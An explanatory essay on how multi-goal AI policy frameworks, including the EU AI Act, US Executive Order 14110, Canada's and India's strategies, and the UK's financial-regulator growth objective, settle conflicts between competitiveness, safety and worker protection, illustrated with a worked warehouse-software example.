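# How AI policy frameworks with several goals resolve conflicts between those goals

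## Which goals the frameworks state and how they collide

An AI policy framework is a text in which a government states its goals for artificial intelligence and, in varying detail, how it plans to achieve them. Most frameworks state several goals, often within a page or two. These typically include a competitive AI industry, safe products, respect for fundamental rights and decent treatment of workers. Any law, order or strategy that states two or more goals for AI policy is a multi-goal framework. People sometimes call such a framework an "omnibus". In the EU, that word also means a law that amends several others, such as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed the EU's AI Act and its regulations on aviation safety and machinery.

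The goals sometimes conflict, and someone then has to choose between them. It may be the legislature, an agency or a judge, but quite often it is the company that buys the software.

### Three kinds of framework

The frameworks are binding laws, executive orders or national strategies, and the practical difference lies in what happens to someone who ignores them.

A binding law creates duties that authorities and courts can enforce. The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is a regulation that only another law can change. It applies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it, and it covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

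An executive order is a written instruction from the US president, mostly to federal agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for the US Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example from labour policy. The first President Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed this policy in 1993, the second President Bush restored it in 2001, and Obama reversed it again in 2009.

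President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, in October 2023. Its closing section ruled out any right that a person could enforce in court against the government, so a worker could not have sued an agency for neglecting the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 as one of more than seventy orders and memoranda on a single list (Federal Register, 2025).

In a national strategy, a government announces what it plans to fund, build or propose to parliament, but the strategy has no legal force. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) includes commitments to modernize privacy law and introduce online safety laws, but companies will have no new legal obligations until Parliament passes the bills. Baxter (2026) called the strategy high-level and light on timelines and details in *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new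 AI strategy*, a Canadian Press report.

### What the texts list

Article 1 of the AI Act states all the Act's goals in one sentence. The Act is meant to make the EU's internal market work better and to encourage the use of AI that people can trust, "while ensuring a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, and to support innovation. The word "while" joins the goals without ranking them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version of the Act that marks the recent changes, shows that the 2026 amendments left this sentence unchanged. The sentence does not name workers, but its protection of health, safety and fundamental rights covers them, and a separate clause lets member states keep or pass rules more favourable to them.

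Order 14110 had a longer list. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out eight principles:

1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. The United States should lead through responsible innovation, competition and collaboration.
3. AI development should support American workers.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. Consumers must keep their legal protections.
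6. Government must protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. The federal government should manage the risks of its own AI use and hire people who understand the technology.
8. The country should lead internationally, on safeguards as well as on technology.

Executive Order 14110 listed safety first among its eight principles. However, it told agencies to follow all eight "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and that instruction gave the first principle no more weight than the others. The safety principle also included a competing goal, since it closed with the aim of addressing risks "without unduly reducing" AI's benefits.

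Canada's strategy has three themes, each with two "pillars". Trust covers protection from AI harms and partnerships with allied countries, opportunity covers skills and shared prosperity, and sovereignty covers Canadian computing infrastructure and globally competitive Canadian companies. A press release, the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), describes security and safety as "paramount", which sounds as if they rank above the other goals. But the strategy's expected outcomes suggest a different priority, since they include a target of raising business adoption of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and no numerical target for protection from harm.

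### Goal conflict and its look-alikes

Two stated goals conflict when a decision that serves one more must serve the other less, but not every pair conflicts. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, a law article on agencies with several goals, borrows a distinction from economics. Two tasks are complements if work on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder.

The Canadian government holds that safety and growth are complements. Its strategy states that "Trust is not a brake on innovation", because people will not adopt technology they think is dangerous, so protecting them speeds up adoption. There is some evidence for this. The government cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI, and it treats low trust and low AI literacy as the main barriers to adoption. The argument seems right for a person deciding whether to use a chatbot,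 but it is much weaker when one person adopts the technology and another lives with the consequences. A warehouse worker's distrust of monitoring software does not stop the employer from installing it, although the employer might reconsider if enough workers resigned.

Bias testing creates a conflict between equal treatment and privacy that trust cannot remove. To find out whether hiring software marks down applicants of a certain ethnic origin, its maker usually needs to know the ethnic origin of some applicants, which EU privacy law protects especially closely. More testing therefore exposes more private data. The EU's new Article 4a, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, lets makers of high-risk systems process such data only where bias detection strictly requires it and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, will not do the job.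 They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

Vague goals are easy to mistake for conflicting ones. Order 14110 opposed uses of AI that encourage "undue worker surveillance" but did not define "undue", so two officials could disagree about whether it covers counting a packer's scans per hour. A definition would settle that disagreement, but vague wording can also hide a real conflict between goals. If "undue" turns out to mean "more than the employer's business needs justify", officials still have to choose how much privacy to give up for a given gain in output.

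Other goals compete only for money or staff. Canada's strategy includes $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models, and another $50 million for a programme that helps artists use AI. Money spent on one is not available for the other, but helping artists does not make models less safe, and with a larger budget the government could do more of both. Any two goals seem to conflict on a fixed budget, so it helps to ask whether more money would resolve the conflict.

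Sometimes more resources would remove only part of a conflict. Biber's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve new drugs promptly and also make sure they are safe and effective. If applications sit in a queue, hiring more reviewers speeds up approval without reducing safety. If the agency is waiting for a longer trial that might reveal a rare side effect, more reviewers won't help, and it has to choose between patients who need the drug now and patients whom the drug might harm.

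### An employer buys software

A single purchase can illustrate the conflict between competitiveness and worker protection. Suppose a warehouse company wants software that logs what each employee does through the shift and ranks job applicants, and a legislature is writing the rules for such software. Both functions are already contentious. The complaints in *AI For All of Us* (2026), a policy report by the Australian union SDA, include intrusive surveillance, unsafe workloads and biased hiring algorithms. Employers and unions disagree about the remedies. One union proposal would make employers consult workers about AI, and the Minerals Council of Australia titled its briefing on such ideas *Proposals to use AI to expand union control in the workplace* (2025).

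Here is what the lawmaker would do for each goal, taken alone:

1. For competitiveness, let the company switch the software on tomorrow, with little paperwork and the same rules across the whole market. The Canadian government cites forecasts that wider AI adoption will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year, and a company whose rivals already have the software will not want to wait.
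2. For workers' privacy, restrict what the software records, keep it out of breaks and toilets, and require early deletion.
3. For equal treatment, make the vendor test the rankings for bias and make the employer explain rejections. The European Commission's *AI Act* page uses hiring to show why AI needs rules at all: when nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, it is hard to tell whether it treated an applicant unfairly.
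4. For safety at work, cap the pace that the software can set. In the ACTU's *AI Plan welcomed by Australian Unions* (2025), the Australian Council of Trade Unions blames AI for "engineered standards" that intensify work in warehouses and elsewhere. But the lawmaker might also want more monitoring, for instance a camera that notices when a forklift driver is falling asleep.

Competitiveness conflicts with each of the other goals somewhere. Less obviously, worker protection combines several goals that can conflict with each other. The bias test needs data that a privacy rule would keep from the vendor, and the forklift camera protects the driver's life by monitoring the driver's face. A lawmaker who always sides with workers still has to decide which of their interests to put first.

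Existing frameworks cover AI at work unevenly. The AI Act treats software for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk, so it must meet set requirements. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work, except in systems meant for medical or safety reasons. Order 14110 had one sentence opposing AI that would undermine rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance or create new health and safety risks. That sentence gave no guidance on what to do when avoiding one of these harms meant accepting another.

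The Canadian government's answer is "pro-worker" AI, which assists people instead of replacing them. The government cites an OECD survey in which 80 percent of workers said that AI helped them do their jobs better. Workers who used AI were also four times more likely to say that things like their job satisfaction and health had benefited. The survey is decent evidence about people who use AI as a tool, but it provides little evidence about people whom the software monitors and none about applicants it ranked too low to get the job.

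### Why drafters leave the conflict open

Drafters usually know about these clashes. They say nothing about them partly because a framework needs supporters, and supporters want to find their own goal in the text. In the foreword to Canada's strategy, the minister mentions more than 11,000 consultation submissions and says the strategy reflects the voices of labour groups, environmental groups, Indigenous leaders and people worried about economic growth, among others. If the strategy had put growth above job security, or the reverse, the government would have lost some of these supporters.

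Australia's *National AI Plan* (2025) shows how leaving goals unranked can help a government win support. The government introduces it as a plan to grow the country's AI industry. In their foreword, ministers measure success partly by how well the country protects workplace rights, just before a passage about a more competitive Australia. Because the plan does not rank these goals, unions could welcome the first without accepting that the second might override it, and the ACTU did praise the plan's "strong commitments to protecting workplace rights". This is what one would expect if ministers had left out a ranking to win over the unions, but it does not prove that they did.

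Drafters also cannot foresee every case. Biber points out that ranking goals settles less than it appears to. Congress seems to have told the National Park Service to put conservation ahead of facilities for visitors, but the agency must still decide how much tourist development is too much. Legislators delegate such questions largely to save time. In a recent example, the AI Act gives the European Commission until August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements may give way, for certain products, to equivalent rules in other EU laws.

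The least flattering reason for leaving goals in conflict is that it lets legislators blame the agency for whichever choice goes badly. Congress requires the Food and Drug Administration both to keep dangerous drugs off the market and to review drugs promptly, and it can summon the agency's head to a hearing over a failure at either. Drafters don't write this motive down, so it is harder to document than the others, but the incentive is clear.

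### Coherence and safety outcomes

Whether it matters that a framework's text leaves the choice between goals open depends on whether one is measuring coherence or safety outcomes. Coherence means settling the same conflict the same way across cases, agencies and years, in line with the text. A safety outcome is a measurable result in the world, such as accidents, exposures or harmful systems kept off the market.

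A rule can be coherent and unsafe. If the legislature writes that output prevails whenever it conflicts with safety at work, every inspector in every region can apply the rule identically while the software sets whatever pace moves the most boxes and injuries go up. Injuries can also fall under an incoherent regime. If inspectors are strict in one region and lax in another, a company that cannot predict which it will get might slow the line everywhere. Coherence and safety therefore need separate evidence. Coherence can be assessed by comparing decisions in similar cases, and safety by injury figures, ideally set against those of similar workplaces under other rules.

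When a framework leaves conflicts between its goals open, it is harder to show that an agency has acted inconsistently with it. If the text lists competitiveness and worker protection without ranking them, an agency can favour either one and still comply. The only remaining check is whether the agency treats similar cases alike.

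## Ranking the goals in the text

A legislature can try to settle conflicts between goals in advance with a priority rule, a provision that says which goal takes priority. How much the rule settles depends on its wording. Officials applying "safety comes first", "safety comes first so far as reasonably possible" and "between equal options, choose the safer one" to the same facts can reach different decisions. A framework can also rank its goals implicitly, through its rules on who has to prove what.

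### Four strengths of priority rule

Under a strict ranking, the decision-maker compares the options on the top goal alone and considers the next goal only to break an exact tie. Philosophers and economists call this a lexical ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only for words that share the first. A floor, by contrast, rules out every option below some minimum and leaves open how to choose among the rest.

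Drafters often find a strict ranking too rigid and add a qualifier such as "so far as reasonably possible". Its effect depends on which goal it modifies. If an inspectorate must protect workers so far as reasonably possible, its officials can stop when further protection would cost too much. If it must protect workers and, so far as reasonably possible, promote growth, the qualifier applies only to the lower-ranked goal. Officials must then promote growth where they can do so without weakening worker protection.

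A tie-breaker is weaker, since it applies only when the options are otherwise equal.

The remaining kind of priority rule contains no ranking words. It sets a default for when nobody acts or the evidence is inconclusive. If an employer may install monitoring software unless an inspector proves it dangerous, competitiveness takes priority when neither danger nor safety can be proved. If the employer must first prove the software safe, worker protection takes priority in those cases.

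### One decision under different rules

The warehouse software example shows how much these rules can differ. Suppose the software sets the pace of work, and the lawmaker can ban it (option A), allow it with a cap on the pace (option B) or allow it without conditions (option C). Analysts score each option from 0 to 100 on safety and on competitiveness. The scores are invented, and real agencies seldom have scores this clear.

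| Option | Safety | Competitiveness | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 30% safety, 70% competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ban | 90 | 20 | 55 | 41 |
| B: allow with a cap | 89 | 80 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| C: allow without conditions | 60 | 95 | 77.5 | 84.5 |

A strict safety-first ranking requires A, because A scores 90 on safety and B scores 89. The warehouse gives up 60 points of competitiveness for one point of safety, and the ranking would still require A if B scored 100 on competitiveness.

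If the lawmaker instead treats any option within five points of the safest as equally safe, and chooses the most competitive of those, A and B qualify and B wins. Any tolerance from one point to just under thirty gives the same result. At thirty, C also qualifies and wins. The exact tolerance therefore matters little in this example, but somebody still has to choose it, because "reasonably" doesn't specify a number.

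With equal weights, B wins again. C overtakes B once the weight on safety falls below about 34%, and A wins only if that weight exceeds 98%. In this case, a strict ranking amounts to valuing one point of safety above sixty points of competitiveness, which few legislators would defend if asked directly.

No two options have the same safety score, or the same total under either set of weights, so a tie-breaker never applies here and the lawmaker has to choose by some other method. An official could treat 90 and 89 as equal for practical purposes, and a tie-breaker in favour of competitiveness would then lead to B. But that result would depend on a tolerance the official had adopted without saying so.

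So a strict ranking ignores large losses on the lower goal, while softer wording avoids them by leaving the choice to whoever applies it. That makes decisions less consistent, because under "so far as reasonably possible", one inspector can choose B and another C, and both can defend the decision. With a strict ranking, anyone with the scores can check whether an agency followed it. However, a strict ranking shifts the dispute to the measurements, since a vendor whose consultants raise B's safety score by two points changes the legally required choice.

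Tolerances also add up. Suppose an agency may give up at most five points of safety in any one decision, and it makes one decision a year that gives up four. After five years safety is twenty points lower, although the agency followed the rule every time. Measuring each decision against a fixed starting level would prevent this.

### A ranked growth goal in UK financial regulation

The best-documented recent test of a ranking that includes competitiveness comes from the regulation of banks and insurers, not AI. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to keep banks and insurers sound. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* gave both regulators an objective to facilitate the international competitiveness of the UK economy, particularly its financial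 services, and the economy's growth in the medium to long term.

The wording ranks this objective below the existing ones. The FCA must advance it "so far as reasonably possible" and "as a secondary objective", and the duty applies only while the FCA is acting as its primary objectives require. The PRA has a parallel duty. The Act also lets the Treasury make recommendations to the FCA on how to carry out the growth duty, so ministers can influence what counts as reasonable without changing the order of the goals.

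The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee examined the results in *Growing pains* (2025). Its chair, Baroness Noakes, summarised the findings in a March 2026 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)* (2026). She said that the new objectives "do not override" the primary ones. Witnesses had told the committee that regulators inundated firms with requests for information, and that complying with the rules cost considerably more in the UK than elsewhere. The committee attributed much of this to a culture of risk aversion. It also could not find a clear account of how the regulators were supposed to produce growth in the wider economy.

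One of the committee's complaints involved a real conflict between goals. Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but can limit how much it lends. The PRA applies the Basel rules, global standards aimed at international banks, in full to mid-sized domestic lenders. The committee wanted a more proportionate approach based on supervisors' judgement. By March 2026 the PRA had simplified the regime for small lenders, but Noakes described it as unreceptive to the committee's approach for mid-sized ones.

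HM Treasury (2025) replied formally that September, and the committee found the reply inadequate. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report* (2025), the committee objected that only two of the Treasury's proposed metrics addressed how finance supports wider growth. It also repeated its request for an independent international comparison of regulatory costs, which the Treasury thought would duplicate existing work. In its second reply, in December, the Treasury reaffirmed its commitment to the secondary objectives.

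The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was franker about the conflict in its own *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report 2024/25* (2025). Its chief executive said the FCA had proposed around fifty growth initiatives to the prime minister and chancellor, ten of which were complete. He acknowledged that "the push for growth may lead to greater risks" in some cases, and asked for an open debate with government and parliament. The FCA had discussed measures of "tolerable failures" or "tolerable harm", which would show how much extra risk the country was accepting in return for growth.

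That is close to the five-point tolerance in the warehouse example. Parliament had said which goal came first, and the regulator wanted to know how much of it could be given up, but it did not get an answer. Noakes told the Lords that the committee did not fully agree with the FCA's calls for ministers to set its risk appetite, but did want ministers to be more specific about the policies they expected regulators to carry out. The government's strategy for the sector did not address the matter.

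The regulators sent the committee updates in June 2026, the FCA on the 12th and the PRA on the 25th. The PRA's chief executive, Woods (2026), called embedding the secondary objective "a top priority" in its letter and described the work as in line with the primary objectives. More than 65 of roughly 80 eligible small lenders had opted for a simpler set of rules. Cuts to reporting requirements should save banks about £26 million a year. The PRA was taking an average of 28 days to decide whether to approve a senior manager, down from 62 a little over a year earlier.

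On one reading of this record, the ranking held. Woods refused to set up a large formal staff exchange with the firms the PRA supervises because of the risk of conflicts of interest and regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve its industry. The PRA's stubbornness over capital for mid-sized banks frustrated the committee, but a depositor would expect it from an agency told to put soundness first.

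The other reading is that the regulators neglected the growth goal. In the March debate Noakes said "we lack the evidence for whether we will get growth", either in the sector or in the economy. She was also unsure whether the regulators could shed their risk-averse culture. An opinion piece in the trade publication GlobalCapital, *FCA and PRA’s growth objective is not fit for purpose*, argued that the government should clarify the objective or scrap it.

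The evidence does little to show which of these readings is right, because most of the reported progress involved little conflict between goals. A quicker decision on whether to approve a senior manager helps the bank and does not harm depositors if the checks are just as thorough, so an unranked duty to work faster would have produced the same progress.

Capital is a harder case, and a different body made the most visible change there. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the whole financial system, lowered its benchmark for the capital that banks need by one percentage point, to 13% of risk-weighted assets. Woods attributes the cut to better measurement of risk and to some banks having become less important to the system. He describes 13% as the level that, in the committee's judgement, would best support long-term GDP growth.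 That judgement concerns one overall quantity, and the ranking of soundness above growth plays no visible part in it.

On balance, the ranking seems to have held. The growth duty seems to have changed how the regulators spend their time more than how much risk they will accept. It is unknown whether anyone is less safe as a result, because serious bank failures are rare and three years is too short to detect a small change in their frequency.

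If a legislature gave a labour inspectorate the same clause for AI at work, the inspectorate would probably clear tested software faster and drop duplicate forms, as the PRA did. It would not have to lift a cap on packing speed. But employers would eventually ask how many back strains a year are tolerable, and the inspectorate would not find the answer in the clause.

### India's tie-breaker

The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a committee that the electronics and IT ministry appointed, set out seven principles, or sutras. The third ranks innovation above restraint only as a tie-breaker, though its title, "Innovation over Restraint", suggests a strict ranking. It states, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." The word "responsible" narrows the rule further, since an official who considers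 a product irresponsible has no reason to apply it.

The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's official summary, omits the condition when it lists the prioritisation of innovation over restraint as a key takeaway. The full sentence, with the condition, appears later in the same document. Anyone who reads only the takeaways will think the committee wrote a much stronger rule than it did.

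Other passages in the guidelines support several different rankings of the goals, so an official could quote the guidelines accurately to justify either restricting a product or allowing it. The committee wants a framework that balances "twin objectives", encouraging innovation and protecting people from harm, and it calls these interests "seemingly competing but in fact complementary". It also names economic growth, inclusive development, resilience and global competitiveness as the "primary goal at this stage". Yet it makes trust the foundational principle for all AI development, and its "People First" principle prioritises ethical safeguards and safety.

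The Wire, an Indian news site, argued that the third principle in effect creates "a presumption in favour of deployment" when regulators face uncertainty or competing interests. This goes too far on competing interests, because the principle is only a tie-breaker. If a product raises both output and injuries, other things are not equal, and the principle does not settle the conflict.

The claim about uncertainty is stronger. If an inspector has no injury records for a new warehouse system, it looks no more dangerous than the old one on the available evidence. The options then seem equal, so under the tie-breaker the inspector should favour the innovation. New technology usually arrives without such records, so the tie-breaker could apply quite often in practice, even though it never applied to the scores in the table. The committee's other recommendations also favour innovation. It wants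 a risk framework based on empirical evidence of harm, prefers voluntary measures while the industry is young, and advises regulators to avoid compliance-heavy regimes.

The practical effect is limited because the guidelines create no new legal duties. The committee thought a separate AI law unnecessary for now and expected existing regulators to keep enforcing existing laws. The Press Information Bureau counts employment law among those laws, and an employer who breaks it cannot use the third principle as a defence. The tie-breaker is more likely to matter when a ministry is deciding whether to write a new rule, for instance on software that sets the pace of work.

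### The burden of proof as a ranking

A US draft bill from October 2026 ranks its goals through procedure. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had been circulating the confidential draft among members of Congress when Politico published it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block the release or use of a model only in narrow cases:

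1. The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
2. It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
3. It comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes two provisions that add to this burden. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators who check the models. It would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

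The model stays on the market by default, so the developer wins whenever the evidence is inconclusive. In drug approval and much of nuclear and aviation safety law, by contrast, a manufacturer must show that a product is safe before selling it.

A little arithmetic shows how a standard of proof ranks goals. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss if a dangerous model stays available, and *K* the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected loss when

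*pL* > (1 − *p*)*K*, which is the same as *p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If a disaster would do ten times as much harm as mistakenly blocking a model, a court that wanted to minimise expected harm would block the model whenever the probability of disaster was above about 9%. Under the usual test in civil cases, whether danger is more likely than not, the court would block it only above 50%. That threshold minimises expected harm only if allowing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one are equally harmful. Whoever sets the standard of proof therefore also decides how much weight safety gets against competitiveness, usually without saying so.

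The risk must also be imminent. A court could be almost certain that a model would eventually help someone build a weapon and still have to refuse the order because the danger was not close enough in time.

A reasonable argument for putting the burden on the government is that an administration that can stop a product on thin evidence can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim, who criticizes the draft, thinks this fear motivated it, and describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch". The fear is a good reason to have an independent court decide, but a much weaker one for telling the court to consider only the harm of blocking a product, or for barring the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for what counts as a safe model, which Hashim says the draft also does.

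The default would be hard to change later because the draft would override some state laws on AI, including those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stronger rules of that kind would then need a new act of Congress. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, although he prefers the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

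Such a bill would do little for warehouse workers. Software that injured forty packers by overworking them would fall below the threshold, and software that injured sixty would still not be covered, because overwork is not one of the three listed causes. The draft leaves civil rights laws unchanged, so a rejected applicant could still challenge a biased ranking.

The burden of proof matters just as much in ordinary workplace law. If an inspector must show that software setting the pace for packers caused injuries, the company can keep using it until enough people have been hurt to prove the case. Requiring the company to show beforehand that the pace is safe spares the packers those injuries, but the company may lose orders to a faster rival during the trial.

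## Bans, minimum protections and savings clauses

A company can show that a packing pace is safe only if somebody has decided how safe is safe enough. A lawmaker can write that decision into the text as a floor, which no gain on another goal can justify going below. The decision-maker then picks the most competitive of the options that meet it:

maximise competitiveness, subject to safety ≥ *F*

Here *F* is the level of the floor.

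### The level of the floor

The invented safety scores for the warehouse software were 90 for a ban (option A), 89 for a cap on the pace (B) and 60 for use without conditions (C). The formula gives a different answer at each of these floors:

| Floor *F* | Options that qualify | Most competitive of them | Its competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | A | A: ban | 20 |
| 70 | A, B | B: allow with a cap | 80 |
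| 60 | A, B, C | C: allow without conditions | 95 |

The same clause can therefore produce a ban, a cap or no conditions at all, depending on the floor the lawmaker sets. Any floor above 60 and up to 89 leads to B, so a lawmaker unsure whether to write 70 or 80 could write either. Raising the floor from 89 to 90, however, lowers competitiveness by 60 points. At 91 even a ban falls short, because packers also get hurt in warehouses without the software, so the formula gives no answer.

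Under a floor, safety above the minimum earns no credit. With *F* at 60, C wins, although B scores 29 points higher on safety and 15 points lower on competitiveness, a trade many legislators would accept. But a fixed floor limits the total loss of safety when an agency gives up a few points in every decision.

Legislators can put a number on *F* for noise, radiation or injury rates. The harm done when an employer's software analyses a worker's face is much harder to quantify, so for harms like this legislators usually describe a use of the technology and then ban it or attach conditions to it, as the EU did in the AI Act.

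### Four categories of AI system

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) sets out the Act's four risk categories. Applied to a warehouse, they look like this:

| Category | Warehouse example | What the Act requires | Which goal prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Software that infers packers' moods from their faces | Nobody may sell or use it | Rights and safety, whatever the gain in output |
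| High-risk systems (Article 6) | Software that ranks job applicants | The vendor must meet set requirements before selling it | Neither outright: the product stays legal, at a cost |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions | People must know that they are dealing with AI | Competitiveness, apart from the cost of a notice |
| Everything else | Software that forecasts orders | Nothing, though companies may follow voluntary codes | Competitiveness |

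Where a ban applies, protection takes priority over other goals, however large their benefits. Software that reads warehouse workers' moods would be illegal even if it doubled output. But the definitions of some bans already include a weighing of harms. The ban on manipulative AI applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Scoring people on their social behaviour is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or based on data from an unrelated context.

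Under the EU AI Act, vendors may sell high-risk systems if they meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. The Act does not specify how much risk may remain after that, and largely leaves the decision to companies, standards bodies and courts. The requirements for hiring and staff management software were postponed and apply only from December 2027.

The length of the high-risk list is also a choice between goals, because a longer list would protect more people but burden more companies. Annex III of the Act names eight areas, including employment, but only the specific uses listed under each area count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) justifies this partly on the grounds that it spares most AI systems in those areas unnecessary burdens.

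### What the Act gives a warehouse worker

Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work and in education. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the workplace ban, according to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025), a post on the labour law blog Global Workplace Law & Policy. The Act's recitals give two reasons for the ban. The technology is unreliable because emotions look different across cultures and even in the same person, and workers are in a weak position to refuse it.

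The European Commission reads "workplace" broadly, so the ban covers warehouses, vans, video calls and job interviews, and protects contractors and volunteers as well as employees. However, it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. It therefore prohibits an employer from inferring workers' moods from how they type but not from the wording of their messages, though workers might mind both equally.

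The Commission wants authorities to read the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly:

- Safety means life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify.
- Monitoring general stress levels, or looking for signs of burnout, does not qualify either.
- The use must be strictly necessary for the medical or safety purpose, and no less intrusive method may be available. What the employer says the business needs does not count.

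Besides recruitment software, Annex III lists software for deciding on promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance. The warehouse software that logs each packer's shift and ranks applicants is on the list twice. A vendor cannot avoid this by having a manager approve the results. Angene (2026), writing for the law firm DLA Piper in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, points out that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final one.

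Article 26(7) requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it does not give workers a right to refuse the system. Some workers have stronger rights under other laws, and the Commission notes that EU employment law also requires employers to consult workers when introducing such technology. Article 26(7) is one of the postponed rules, so it too applies to hiring and staff management systems only from December 2027.

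The Act's first recital stops member states from restricting AI unless the Act explicitly authorises it, because separate national rules would split the EU market. Article 2(11) authorises the EU and member states to keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers in terms of protecting their rights" when employers use AI. The Commission adds that collective agreements may also go further than the Act. A member state could, for instance, forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

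The EU thus set minimum protections and let national legislatures strengthen them. This hurts competitiveness, since a company with warehouses in six countries may face six sets of rules. The Act aims for a single market, but its drafters gave up some uniformity to allow stronger protection for workers.

### Savings clauses

Article 2(11) is a savings clause, a provision that leaves other laws, rights or freedoms untouched, and the Act has several more. Its ninth recital, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes the Act as complementary to EU law on consumers, workers and product safety, and preserves the rights and remedies people have under those laws. An applicant can therefore still sue for discrimination even if the ranking software meets every requirement of the AI Act.

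Data protection law also continues to apply. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote the clause that says so and left two exceptions, one of which permits processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for bias testing.

A savings clause avoids a conflict by leaving it to another law, which works only if that law deals with the matter. Article 2(11) preserves detailed rules on monitoring staff in countries that have them, but elsewhere it preserves only parliament's unused power to make such rules. Savings clauses can also protect companies, as the no-licensing clause in the US president's Executive Order 14409 does.

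### The exit from the high-risk category

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk requirements under Article 6(3), which is meant for systems that pose no significant risk. The vendor has to show that the system does one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
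3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system qualifies for the exception if it meets any one of the conditions. The European Commission explains that nobody then separately assesses whether the system is dangerous, and accepts that some risks may remain. It wants vendors and authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly, because they allow an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

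Systems that profile people can never use the exit from the high-risk category. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Software that converts CVs into a common format could therefore leave the category, but software that ranks applicants or rates packers from their scanning logs could not. The rule also protects recruiters. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern, and the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It meets the third condition but stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

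Vendors have an incentive to build a ranking tool out of small parts that look harmless. When parts work together, the Commission therefore assesses them as one system, so a module that only sorts CVs loses its exemption if its output is used in the ranking.

The weak point is that the vendor makes the assessment. It must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can request this documentation. The Digital Omnibus kept these duties but shortened the registration entry to cut costs. If a vendor interprets the conditions loosely, its product stays on the market without the high-risk safeguards until an authority checks. The Commission's reading is not final, and the draft was open for public comment until 23 June 2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

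### Anger in a call centre, fatigue in a lorry

Suppose a call centre buys software that detects anger in voices. The European Commission considers it illegal to use the software on employees, but not on customers, for example to help staff cope with difficult callers. When used on customers, the software is still high-risk and subject to the Act's transparency rules.

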